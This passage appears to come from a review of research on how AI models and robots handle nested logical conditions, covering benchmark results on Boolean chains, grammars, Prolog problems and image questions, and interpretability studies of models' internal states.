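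The kind of mistake can be as informative as the number of mistakes. Hill's agent walked to the object it should have avoided, which revealed its wrong rule in a way that a timeout would not have. *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, includes a task that could reveal even more. The robot has to put all the objects that satisfy an OR instruction, and no others, into a basket. If the instruction is "red or cube" and the basket ends up with only the red cubes, the robot has treated OR as AND. If the basket is correct except for one red ball on the floor beside it, the ball probably slipped from the gripper.

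The 300 demonstrations for this task contain only commands with a single colour or shape. OR never appears in them, so the test involves more than longer instructions, and a robot that passes must have learned the meaning of OR from other training. The test also changes how the scene looks, so one can attribute a failure to OR only after checking that the robot still follows "red" and "cube" separately under the same changes.

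## Pretrained language and vision-language models on nested conditions

Pretrained language models raise the same difficulty as X2Real's robot, because nobody outside the company that built a model knows how deeply nested the conditions in its earlier training were. Without knowing that depth, outsiders cannot run a strict extrapolation test. They can measure accuracy at depths 2, 5 and 20, but if it falls, the conditions may have been nested more deeply than those in training, the model may have misread a long input, or small errors may have added up.

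Small networks show how much the missing information matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, trained 120 transformers from scratch on sequences of nested brackets of eight types. At each closing bracket, the network had to predict the type. Every sequence had 194 tokens, so the depth could vary without the length. For the 114 networks that mastered their training depths, the table gives the greatest depth at which they still solved at least half of the sequences:

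| Greatest depth in training | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

Varying the number of layers from 2 to 12 made no systematic difference. A network that fails at depth 10 may therefore have reached the limit of its training rather than its design, but an outsider cannot tell which limit a pretrained model has reached.

To make it less likely that the model has memorised the answer, testers can give the operators invented names, write a new grammar for each question, or make the instances so large that the model is unlikely to have seen anything similar. None of these methods reveals the model's cutoff.

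Making a task larger does not always make it harder. One task in BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 collection of reasoning tasks, is to evaluate short expressions such as "(not True) or False". For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) first tried to make this task harder by adding many more clauses, but their reference model stayed accurate at every length because it treated the expression as a line of Python and evaluated it directly. In the final version, parts of an expression can themselves be textual or mathematical statements that the model has to judge true or false. A model that can run code can trivially evaluate a written Boolean formula with known truth values at any length, so nesting in such formulas is a challenge only for a model without an interpreter.

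### Familiar functions under invented names

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave ordinary logical functions names that no model would recognise:

| Expression | True when |
|---|---|
| A BLIF B | A is true and B is false |
| A TARN B | both are false |
| A QUEX B | A is true or B is false |
| A DREM B | both have the same value |
| A ZENT B | exactly one is true (XOR) |

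The prompt defines the operator with a truth table, gives a value for each letter and asks for the value of a chain such as ((A TARN B) TARN C) TARN D. The chains nest only to the left, so the depth equals the number of operations, and one running value is enough at any depth. Rao and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, using 50 chains for each operator and depth. The table compares four familiar operators (AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN) with the first four invented names:

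| Model | Familiar, depth 5 | Invented, depth 5 | Familiar, depth 10 | Invented, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 94% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 87.5% | 94% | 76.5% |

Three of the five models were nearly perfect at depth 10 even when the functions had invented names. The models evidently applied the definitions in the prompt, although logic textbooks cover all of the functions. At depth 5, no model did significantly worse on ZENT than on XOR, which is the same function.

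The comparison of ZENT and XOR would have come out very differently with a lower token limit. When the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR at depth 5 but only 44% on ZENT, because it wrote longer explanations for the unfamiliar operator and the limit cut them off before the answer. With 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT. The 256-token results alone would have wrongly suggested that GPT-4o could not apply XOR's truth table under an unfamiliar name.

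Rao and colleagues did not balance the answers, which makes some operators poor tests. At depth 5, an AND chain has six random values and is false in 63 of 64 cases. A system that always answered "false" to AND and "true" to OR would score about 98%. GPT-4o answered every AND and OR chain correctly with a single token, and the researchers take this as a sign that it had internalised these operators.

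A QUEX chain at depth 9 is false only if the first value is false and the other nine are all true, which happens in one of 1,024 cases. Llama scored 40% on these chains, far less than it would have scored by always answering "true". Its wrong answers averaged two tokens and its correct answers averaged 340, so it mostly failed when it skipped the intermediate steps.

GPT-4o became more accurate as the chains grew. On TARN, it scored 36% at depth 2, where its answers averaged five tokens, and 98% at depth 3, where they averaged 321. In a separate test at depth 2, asking it to show its steps raised its score from 33% to 100%. The increase with depth therefore reflects when the model wrote out its reasoning, and testing only at depth 2 would have badly underestimated it.

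Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers at depth 7. In all of them, its written steps were correct and ended in "true", but it then answered "false". The problem largely disappeared at depth 8. In a second run at depth 7, a prompt that required the model to look up each step in the truth table reduced the errors from 34 in 300 to none. A score based only on final answers would count these errors as failures to evaluate a nested expression, although the model had evaluated it correctly.

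### Grammars written for the test

A grammar newly generated by a program is less open to memorisation than a renamed operator. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues put such a grammar in the prompt and asked models whether the grammar could produce a given string of up to 50 symbols. The grammars had up to several hundred rules of the form "S can become A B". The study appeared in July 2026 but tested its OpenAI models in April and May 2025. The best of the eight models, o3, scored 70%, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63%, o4-mini 59% and GPT-4.1 54%, while the small open models were at chance. All models were close to chance on the longest strings and largest grammars.

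The amount of text the models wrote is more revealing than their scores. As the strings got longer, it peaked early, at around a tenth of the allowed tokens, and then declined. It should have kept growing quickly, because a longer string can be divided into parts in more ways. GPT-5's classification of the GPT-4.1 models' written reasoning shows that they switched from applying the rules to guessing around this peak.

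Petty and colleagues conclude that the best models could succeed on hard cases if they used better strategies. This is plausible for strings of moderate length but doubtful for the longest. Under their theory, the minimum amount of text a model must write is roughly proportional to the number of rules multiplied by the string's length to the power of 1.7. With 500 rules, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 25,000 steps for a string of ten symbols and nearly 390,000 for one of 50. A model that guesses on strings that long may be using its limited budget reasonably.

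RELIC is also harder than evaluating a Boolean concept. The brackets in a concept like "(red AND NOT square) OR blue" show which parts belong together, and the number of steps needed to evaluate such a concept is proportional to its length. In RELIC the model has to search for the structure, so a failure there is only weak evidence that it would fail on Boolean concepts.

Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, came closer to nested conditions. Their prompts define a small programming language for a robot, with keywords such as "v_takv" in place of "loop". The model has to translate instructions into this language, including conditions such as "not holding the key, and holding both the box and the cube". These are the results for four of the ten models on 200 programs with up to ten levels of nesting:

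| Model | Follows the grammar | Has the right effect | Has exactly the intended structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5% | 60% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 60.5% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 34.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 16% | 10% |

The last column is a harsh standard because models often simplified an expression before writing it down, which changes its structure but not its meaning. Getting the right effect matters more when testing whether a model has understood a condition, and GPT-5-mini scored ten times higher on that measure than in the last column.

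Li and colleagues tested one model, Mimo-V2-flash, at different depths. As the maximum depth rose from 2 to 20, the share of its programs that followed the grammar fell from 42% to 10%, and the share with the intended structure fell from 39% to 0.5%. Deeper programs also contain more statements, so length accounts for some of these declines. Written reasoning helped a great deal. Without it, only 9.5% of the programs followed the grammar even at depth 2.

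The researchers also argue that models depend heavily on familiar keywords, but their evidence is thin. Ordinary keywords raised the share of grammatical programs from 21.5% to 24.5%, a difference of six programs out of 200 that could easily be chance.

### Very large instances

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests newer models on much bigger problems. Prolog is a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules. For example, a rule might be that p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) both hold. The model has to decide whether a statement follows from the program, and depth is the number of rules on the longest path from the statement to a fact. At depth 22, the median program is 62,000 tokens long. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problem in about half a second.

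The study used high reasoning effort where a model offered that setting, and allowed most models 64,000 tokens of output. GPT-5.5 did best, remaining highly accurate up to depth 16 and scoring 67% at depth 20 (guessing would score 50%). Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well through depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. Most of the other six models were near chance beyond depth 10.

In Boolean terms, each of these problems is one large conjunction. The programs contain no negation and only one rule for each relation, so a statement is true only if every fact it depends on is present. The nested rules determine which facts the model has to look for. It has to find all of them to confirm a true statement, but it can reject a false one as soon as it finds that one fact is missing.

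As depth increased, most models answered "unprovable" more often. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models were effectively giving up, but occasional lookup errors could also produce this pattern. Suppose that a statement requires 2,000 lookups and that the model overlooks a fact once in every 1,000. It then confirms a true statement only 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 14%, of the time. On a false statement, the same mistake leads to the right answer for the wrong reason. With equal numbers of true and false statements, such a model would score about 57% overall and answer "unprovable" in the great majority of cases.

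The models' explanations fit this account. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 rejected 84 of the 100 false statements, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, they cited a provable fact as missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 true statements on the grounds that conditions were missing, although the program contained them.

Since deeper programs are also longer, the researchers ran a second experiment in which four open models answered questions of different depths about the same programs. The table gives average accuracy:

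| Depth | Program grows with depth | Program stays at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 2 | 99% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
| 6 | 90% | 77% |
| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

At depth 0, where the model only has to find a single fact, the longer program lowered accuracy by 14 points. With the program's length fixed, accuracy fell by 17 points between depths 0 and 10. Both length and depth therefore affect accuracy. But a deeper statement also depends on more facts, so the experiment does not show whether the models had trouble with nesting or with the number of lookups.

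Strong models do well when the problems are smaller. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models follow a stated convention for negation. Logic programs can treat "not p" in several ways when p is neither proved nor disproved, and the prompt specified which of four conventions to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on all four. The problems had a fixed complexity, so the result shows that these models can apply an explicit definition of NOT, but it doesn't show how deeply they can nest it.

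*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) asked models to count possibilities after up to four operations in a row, such as choosing some objects, choosing again from those and arranging the result. Accuracy fell with each added operation for all the models, including GPT-5.5, although it fell less for the strongest. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens, and the extra counting steps may have contributed to the decline as much as the nesting did.

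Zhou and colleagues also wrote two versions of each problem in a set, with different wording but the same underlying structure. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved exactly one version in 15% of pairs, compared with 3.5% for GPT-5.5, so the stronger model depended much less on wording.

### Direct answers and separate calls

Zhang and colleagues removed the option of writing out steps altogether. Their prompts defined short Python functions that call one another:

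- lamp(x) returns x + 2
- door(x) returns lamp(x) + 3
- bell(x) returns door(x) + 1

The value of bell(4) is 10, and the depth is 3. Eleven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters could use at most eight tokens to answer. Comment lines kept the prompts equally long at every depth. Accuracy was 88% to 100% at depth 1, but no model exceeded 52% at depth 4 or 15% at depth 8.

The researchers then split each problem into separate calls, one for each function. In the first call, the model evaluated lamp(4), and a program put its answer into the prompt for door(4). At depth 8, this raised the accuracy of the eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models from 1–15% to 43–99%. Mistral-Small-24B still solved 70% of the problems at depth 24, which corresponds to about 98.5% accuracy per call. The models could evidently perform each step, but not many steps in a single direct answer.

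Giving the models more functions per call worked less well. Four of the models could handle two or three functions in one call at least 80% of the time. Given that many per call, they solved 24% to 51% of the problems at depth 8, compared with 43% to 99% with one function per call. This is close to what we would expect from compounding errors, since four calls with 80% accuracy all succeed 41% of the time.

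The three OLMo-2 models gained almost nothing from the split and scored 4% to 6% at depth 8. They must have had trouble with the second prompt, in which a returned value replaced a function. Depth cannot be the reason, because they already did badly with two functions. Two calls succeeded 37% to 59% of the time, but would have succeeded at least 77% of the time if the models had answered each call as accurately as a depth-1 problem. Splitting a problem therefore only helps if the model can use the partial results.

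Zhang and colleagues disabled the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Their results are about direct answers from fairly small models. The functions also form a simple chain, so the model carries forward only one value, whereas for a Boolean concept with two complex branches it must keep one result while it works out the other.

Models can still fail on deeply nested problems when they write out their steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to solve nested arithmetic expressions step by step. All seven were perfect up to depth 4. At depth 8, Qwen3 235B solved 17% and the other six solved none. Most of the models were small or dated from 2024, such as GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3 8B.

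These figures need caution. The study reports 50 problems per level, which cannot produce a score of 17%, although one correct answer out of six would. The main text ranks Claude 3.5 Haiku above DeepSeek V3 on nesting, while the appendix has them the other way round. One of the examples, labelled as depth 6, actually has eight nested operations:

3 + 7 × (6 + 5 × (2 + 5 × (3 + 3 × 4)))

The example also shows why arithmetic is a poor substitute for Boolean logic. Its innermost product is 12 and its final value is 2,740, so the calculations get harder as the nesting gets deeper, whereas a Boolean value is always true or false. The expression can be evaluated from the inside outwards with a single running value, which contradicts Patil and colleagues' claim that the failures occur because an expression of depth d requires 2^d simultaneous partial results.

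### Boolean questions about images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Earlier researchers had found that a system that can answer simple questions about an image may still fail when those questions are combined. In 2020, Gokhale and colleagues introduced VQA-LOL, a dataset that modified and combined ordinary questions about photographs using AND, OR and NOT. CLOSURE, from 2019, tested networks trained on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. High scores on CLEVR did not always carry over to new combinations of familiar phrases.

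Hob-VL, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, uses much larger combinations. Each yes-or-no question combines ten statements, such as "Object A is blue", into a formula with a depth of 6 to 15. A statement can appear more than once in a formula. The images are 1,000 generated scenes and 46 photographs.

The researchers ran eight models in September 2026 with thinking off or at its minimum, and ran GLM-4.6V-FlashX again with thinking on. The table shows the models' accuracy on the symbolic and worded versions of the questions, and their conflict rates on the De Morgan pairs.

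| Model | Accuracy, symbols | Accuracy, words | "Yes" answers, symbols | Conflict rate, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.1% | 48.7% | 75.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.4% | 50.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.8% | 49.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 48.5% | 81.2% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 49.6% | 49.7% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-FlashX, thinking off | 48.6% | 50.4% | 78.3% | 18.9% |
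| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% | 48.9% | 96.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.6% | 50.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-FlashX, thinking on | 63.5% | 51.2% | 54.1% | 36.5% |

Without thinking, every model scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, no better than chance. Several gave the same answer to almost every question. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always answered "no" and Llama 4 Scout almost always "yes", which explains their low conflict rates.

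Qwen3-VL-8B varied its answers more. If it had answered "yes" at random 26% of the time, regardless of the question, it would have contradicted itself in about 38% of pairs. The actual rate was 19%, so its answers depended on something that the two versions of a question share, such as the image or the general shape of the formula. This shared feature did not help it answer correctly.

These results do not show what the same models could do under better conditions. Most of the models were the smaller and cheaper members of their families. In seven of the eight cases, the prompt told the model to respond in exactly one word, so it had to read ten facts from an image and evaluate a formula with 54 to 370 operators and statement mentions without writing out intermediate steps. Under similar restrictions, Zhang and colleagues' models failed most chains of eight simple functions, even though they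 only had to read text.

Thinking raised GLM's accuracy on symbolic questions by 15 points, and almost three quarters of this gain came from questions with a certificate size of 3 or 4, where a few of the ten truth values settle the answer:

| Certificate size | Questions | Symbols, thinking off | Symbols, thinking on | Words, thinking off | Words, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1,772 | 45.7% | 82.6% | 52.9% | 62.2% |
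| 5–6 | 2,856 | 49.0% | 57.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| 7–10 | 1,372 | 51.4% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 44.9% |

The three groups contain different types of formula, so these results are not enough to conclude that the model can combine at most about four facts. The pattern is also less regular within a single type. For example, on formulas that are true if an odd number of five pairs have both statements true, GLM scored 74% at certificate size 5, 48% at size 6 and 62% at size 7.

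The type of formula made a large difference to accuracy. With thinking on and questions in symbols, GLM scored 81% on nested choices of the form "if s then u, otherwise v" but only 52% on whether an odd number of the ten statements are true. The second rule is easy to follow by counting, but the prompt expressed the rule using only AND, OR and NOT, so the model had to either recognise it in a long formula or work through the whole tree.

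The token limit lowered some of these scores. Thinking GLM could use 4,096 tokens, and the limit cut off 826 of its answers across all of Hob-VL's tasks. Of these, 536 were to Boolean questions in words and only 46 to the same questions in symbols. Cut-off answers counted as wrong, which is how accuracy on worded questions with large certificates could fall below 50%. GLM was right on 56% of the worded questions it did answer, so the limit explains only part of the gap between words and symbols. The worded questions were also about five times as long as the symbolic ones.

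Thinking made GLM more accurate but less consistent. Its conflict rate on symbolic questions rose from 19% to 36%, mainly because it answered "yes" less often. It answered both versions of a question correctly in 45% of pairs, up from 39%, but always answering "yes" would score 50%. On questions written in words, its conflict rate rose from 1.7% to 34%. Without thinking, it had answered "yes" to 98.6% of these questions, so it had almost no chance to contradict itself.

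A second task shows that the models could use information from the images. They had to name the one object in a photograph that satisfied two to five conditions, such as being left of B and not above C. Guessing would score 17%, and the best model scored 43% without thinking. With thinking, GLM's score rose from 31% to 74% when the conditions were written in symbols and from 35% to 72% when they were written in words. The conditions were also shorter than in the first task, so GLM had far less to evaluate within its token limit.

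Poor vision may still account for many of the failures on ten statements. Suppose that a model evaluates every formula perfectly but misjudges each statement 5% of the time. It would be right only 67% of the time about whether an odd number of statements are true, because its errors would combine as in a tree of XOR gates. An error rate of 13% per statement would alone produce GLM's score of 52%. Hob-VL does not test the ten statements one at a time, so its scores do not show whether a model misreads the image or cannot evaluate the formula.

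## What the models compute internally

A model's answers alone often can't show whether it evaluated the parts of a nested concept or used a shortcut, so researchers also examine the network's internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes between its input and its output.

### Behaviour and representation

A network is systematic in its behaviour if it answers correctly about new combinations. It is systematic in its representations if it builds its internal states from reusable parts, so that "red" makes the same contribution to "red AND large" as to "NOT red". *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations. It reviews the main tests in language and vision and finds that they mostly measure behaviour. Many also require only the weaker grades of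 systematicity on Hadley's scale.

Psychologists have had the same problem with animals. In one classic task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed pair. Later experiments showed that some animals were only responding to how varied the items were, so success was weaker evidence of a concept of sameness than it had seemed.

If a test allows a shortcut of this kind, a network's result reveals little about its representations. If a network passes a test that allows no such shortcut, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that it has structured representations. Vegner and colleagues point out that a network that passed without structured representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge, so it is worth examining what the network computes internally. A network that fails such a test may lack structured representations, or may have them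 and not use them.

It is also hard to know whether a test is valid. Some of the failures on COGS evidently came from the format of its logical forms. ReCOGS, a revision of COGS, changed that format but not the meaning, and the same networks did much better on new sentence structures.

### Reading, changing and predicting internal states

Suppose a model completes "2 + 3 * 3 =" with 11. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to check whether it computed the product, 9, along the way. The logit lens treats the state at a middle layer as if it were the final one and ranks the words the model would then produce. The product is readable if "9" is among the top ten. The other method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the product from the state. A probe could also learn to predict whether a Boolean concept such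 as "circle AND large" is true.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the value. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the value, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the answer changes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called activation patching. One prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the answer is "True". Changing B to true makes the answer "False". The researchers ran the model on both versions and copied one internal state from the original run into the altered one. If the answer moves back towards "True",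 that state carried information on which the answer depends.

In a related test, Chen and colleagues overwrote the models' internal states for a whole part of the prompt with an average. The facts mattered mainly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers, even when the expression came before the facts. The four models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered directly. These results are good evidence of an orderly computation, but no problem took more than two steps. The analysis also included only the pairs in which a model got both versions right, which were 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B but 35% for Mistral-7B. Guessing would give 25%.

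A third method tests whether the representation of a whole is a fixed function of its parts. If so, the function that turns the state for "jump" into the state for "jump twice" should also turn the state for "walk" into the state for "walk twice". Researchers fit such a function and measure its prediction error. Mu and Goodman applied this idea to messages between networks in their operator test.

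### A Boolean tree, operator by operator

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked models as they evaluated nested formulas in which the correct value of every part was known. Each formula is a full binary tree with AND, OR or XOR at each branch and "True" or "False" at each leaf, for example "((True and False) or (True xor True))". A tree of height h contains 2ʰ − 1 operators. The tallest trees had 31 operators and 32 constants, which gives them a depth (height) of 5 and a length (number of constants) of 32. Half of the 256 formulas of this height were true.

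The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. The prompt numbered every operator, and the model worked through them in order, writing the inputs and the result of each. With this chain of thought, its accuracy stayed above 98% at every height. Its direct answers became less accurate as the trees grew, and at height 5 they were close to the 50% expected from guessing:

| Model, height 5 | Final answer correct | All 31 operators correct |
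|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B, direct answer | 59% | – |
| Ministral 3 8B, chain of thought | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chain of thought | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, chain of thought | 78.1% | 66.4% |

The 59% is not evidence of partial evaluation, because a rule that looks only at the main operator would be right 67% of the time on trees of any height, if the operators and constants are equally common. The rule answers "False" for AND and "True" for OR, which is right 75% of the time on those trees, and it is right 50% of the time on XOR trees.

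To find out when each value becomes readable, Chun and colleagues stopped all 256 solutions at the same point, such as just before the result of operator 11, and collected the internal states at layer 20. They labelled each state with the correct value of operator 11 in that formula. Their measure, manifold capacity, depends on how many dimensions N a random projection of these states needs for a flat boundary to separate "true" from "false":

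capacity = 2/N

If ten dimensions are enough, the capacity is 0.2. With random labels, 256 states would need about 128 dimensions, which gives a capacity of about 0.016. Unlike a probe, the measure does not involve training a classifier.

The capacity for an operator's value rose sharply just before the model wrote that value, then fell back almost to the random level. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the value for the next operator up the tree. A probe, however, could still recover the value with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operators. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains old values but keeps only the currently relevant ones in an easily readable form. The other two models showed the same pattern, as did Ministral on a task in ordinary prose, where it had to decide whether an applicant met nested conditions on age, income, credit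 score and savings.

The second rise remained when the researchers had the model write asterisks in place of the line that restates the earlier values. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model was only about to write those values again. But the experiment does not prove that the answer depends on the pattern, because the model could still attend to the earlier results in the text and the researchers never altered an internal state.

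When the model combined two values, the direction separating "true" from "false" states for the left-hand value was nearly the same wherever the operator stood in the tree, and so was the direction for the right-hand value. This is the most relevant result for systematicity, and it resembles the roles in Smolensky's scheme. The model probably applied one local rule throughout the tree, since a separate method for each part would not be expected to produce this regularity.

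### When no intermediate result appears

Correct answers can also come from a computation with no visible intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied tasks of the form g(f(x)), where the model has to apply f and then g. The prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, and the model answered directly. In one task, it had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word:

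bogus → authentic → auténtico

In another, it had to give the birth year of a film's director:

Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942

The researchers applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B, using only cases in which the model could do both steps separately. In the Spanish task, the English opposite clearly appeared in the middle layers before the translation did. In the film task, the birth year appeared without any readable trace of the director. In the arithmetic tasks, whether the intermediate sum was readable depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling.

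Whether the intermediate result appeared was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22) and much more strongly related to how the model represents words (r² = 0.65). In some tasks, adding the same vector to the representation of any input gives roughly the representation of the correct final answer. The better this works, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat such a composition as a single familiar relation and compute the answer in steps only when they cannot compute it directly.

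The logit lens could miss a value that exists in another form, although a second decoding method gave similar results. Patching also supports the distinction, because it had less effect where no intermediate result was readable. The researchers copied a state from the corresponding German task, which used a different English word, into the Spanish task. The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while the score of the Spanish word for the new English word's opposite rose by 0.20. The score of the German answer rose by 0.24, so the copied state held more than the intermediate word.

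The intermediate result often appeared even when the final answer was wrong. Even Llama 3 405B failed on 39% of the compositions for which it could do both steps.

A direct route is reasonable for a familiar question, but a model cannot store one for every nested concept. It might have one for "not red" but not for the running example. Khandelwal and Pavlick expected step-by-step computation to generalise better, but did not test this.

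Vegner and colleagues describe a clearer case of a model performing well without a sound representation. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted turns extremely well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

### A readable value may go unused

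In 2024, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task with hidden factors that could occur in new combinations. They could decode the factors from its internal states, but the transformer had not learned to use them and failed on the new combinations. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received the decoded factors as input.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets to predict which type of bracket closes next. Probes could read the current depth from the internal states, but removing the directions the probes found barely changed accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking attention to a random position.

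On strings longer and more deeply nested than those in training, the networks were still at least 99.4% accurate. Their attention to the matching bracket remained almost perfect, but the probes for depth became unreliable. Someone who had examined only the probes would have wrongly predicted that the networks would fail. However, further interventions suggested that the depth information helped to direct attention.

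Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, found the opposite for languages that a network can handle by counting, where removing the direction that represents depth almost destroyed accuracy. The two results are compatible because a counting language requires only a count, whereas a network handling 20 types of bracket also has to identify which type is open. Whether a network uses a readable value therefore depends on the task, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

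*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reports an apparent gap between models' knowledge and their performance. It tested twelve open models on inferences such as whether a red car is a red vehicle (it is) and whether a small elephant is a small animal (it is not). Other questions tested whether the models knew that a trench coat is a coat and a turncoat is not. Information about the right answers could be read from every model's internal states with above-chance accuracy, but task scores varied widely, and larger or instruction-tuned models often did worse. On one task, instruction tuning reduced the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's score from 78% to 18%.

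The evidence does not fully support Dhar and colleagues' conclusion that models encode compositional knowledge but do not reliably express it. On two of the three tasks, the probe learned from labelled examples, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Five models also scored exactly 33.33% on the task with the red car, which is the F1 score a system gets on a balanced set by always giving the same answer. These models may have been giving a fixed response to the prompt rather than failing to combine meanings. The researchers made no interventions and say they have not shown a causal link between the internal states and the answers.

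### Predicting performance on longer expressions

If internal structure matters for generalisation, measuring it should help predict which networks will handle longer expressions. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tested this on small transformers. The training commands resembled those in SCAN, and most had no more than two basic actions, as in "jump twice then walk". The test commands had 5 to 12 basic actions.

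A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure. Here it means that a single function T represents "twice" for every action:

state("jump twice") ≈ T(state("jump"))

The homomorphism error is the average squared distance between the two sides. An and Du inserted up to 15 nonsense words into the training commands. As they added more, the error for words like "twice" grew from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

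This is limited evidence, because accuracy varied by only five points and the nonsense words could have affected both quantities separately. An and Du therefore also trained networks with a penalty on the error, which raised accuracy slightly but significantly (p = 0.023). However, they define the state for "jump twice" as the average of the states for its two words. The function in the penalty receives both of those states, so it could keep the penalty low by averaging them, regardless of what the network had learned about "twice". The penalty is also a squared distance, which a network can reduce by making all the numbers in its states smaller. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty made the representations more compositional.

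*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure without this weakness. It compares a phrase's state inside a sentence with its state when the network cannot attend to the rest of the sentence. If the network builds meanings from the parts up, the two states should be similar. A search then finds the tree of phrases that fits best. On COGS and a set of questions about US geography, a network's tree-likeness was a better predictor of its accuracy on new combinations than its accuracy on familiar sentences was. Deeper nesting makes up only a small part of COGS, so this correlation may not hold for depth alone. The recursive models of Yang and colleagues enforce the same independence from context, which removes one source of shortcuts according to their description-length account.

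*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) compares mechanisms more directly. The networks read a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the final order. With five objects, this problem is as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas. Probing and patching revealed two mechanisms. Some networks combined neighbouring rearrangements, then combined the results, covering longer stretches with each layer. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then identified the correct order among those left. The order of the training examples alone could determine which mechanism a network learned.

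Both kinds of network were accurate up to about their training length of 100 rearrangements and then failed abruptly, though those with the first mechanism generally worked on longer sequences before failing. Examining networks' internals can therefore distinguish between networks with the same ordinary test scores, although even the better mechanism had a limit that was not apparent from its structure.

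For the Boolean trees, such evidence could support a specific prediction. Ministral got all 31 operators right in 98% of trees, or an error rate of about 0.06% per operator if errors are independent. At that rate, it would get all 255 operators right in about 85% of trees of height 8. This prediction assumes that the model applies the same rule at every operator. The stable directions for left and right values support that assumption in a way that accuracy alone cannot. The prediction also assumes that attention is still directed to the right earlier results in a text about eight times as long. Researchers could check this by measuring attention at heights 6 and 7, and by patching an earlier result to see whether the next operator's value changes as it should.

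## How people handle complex concepts, and networks trained to match them

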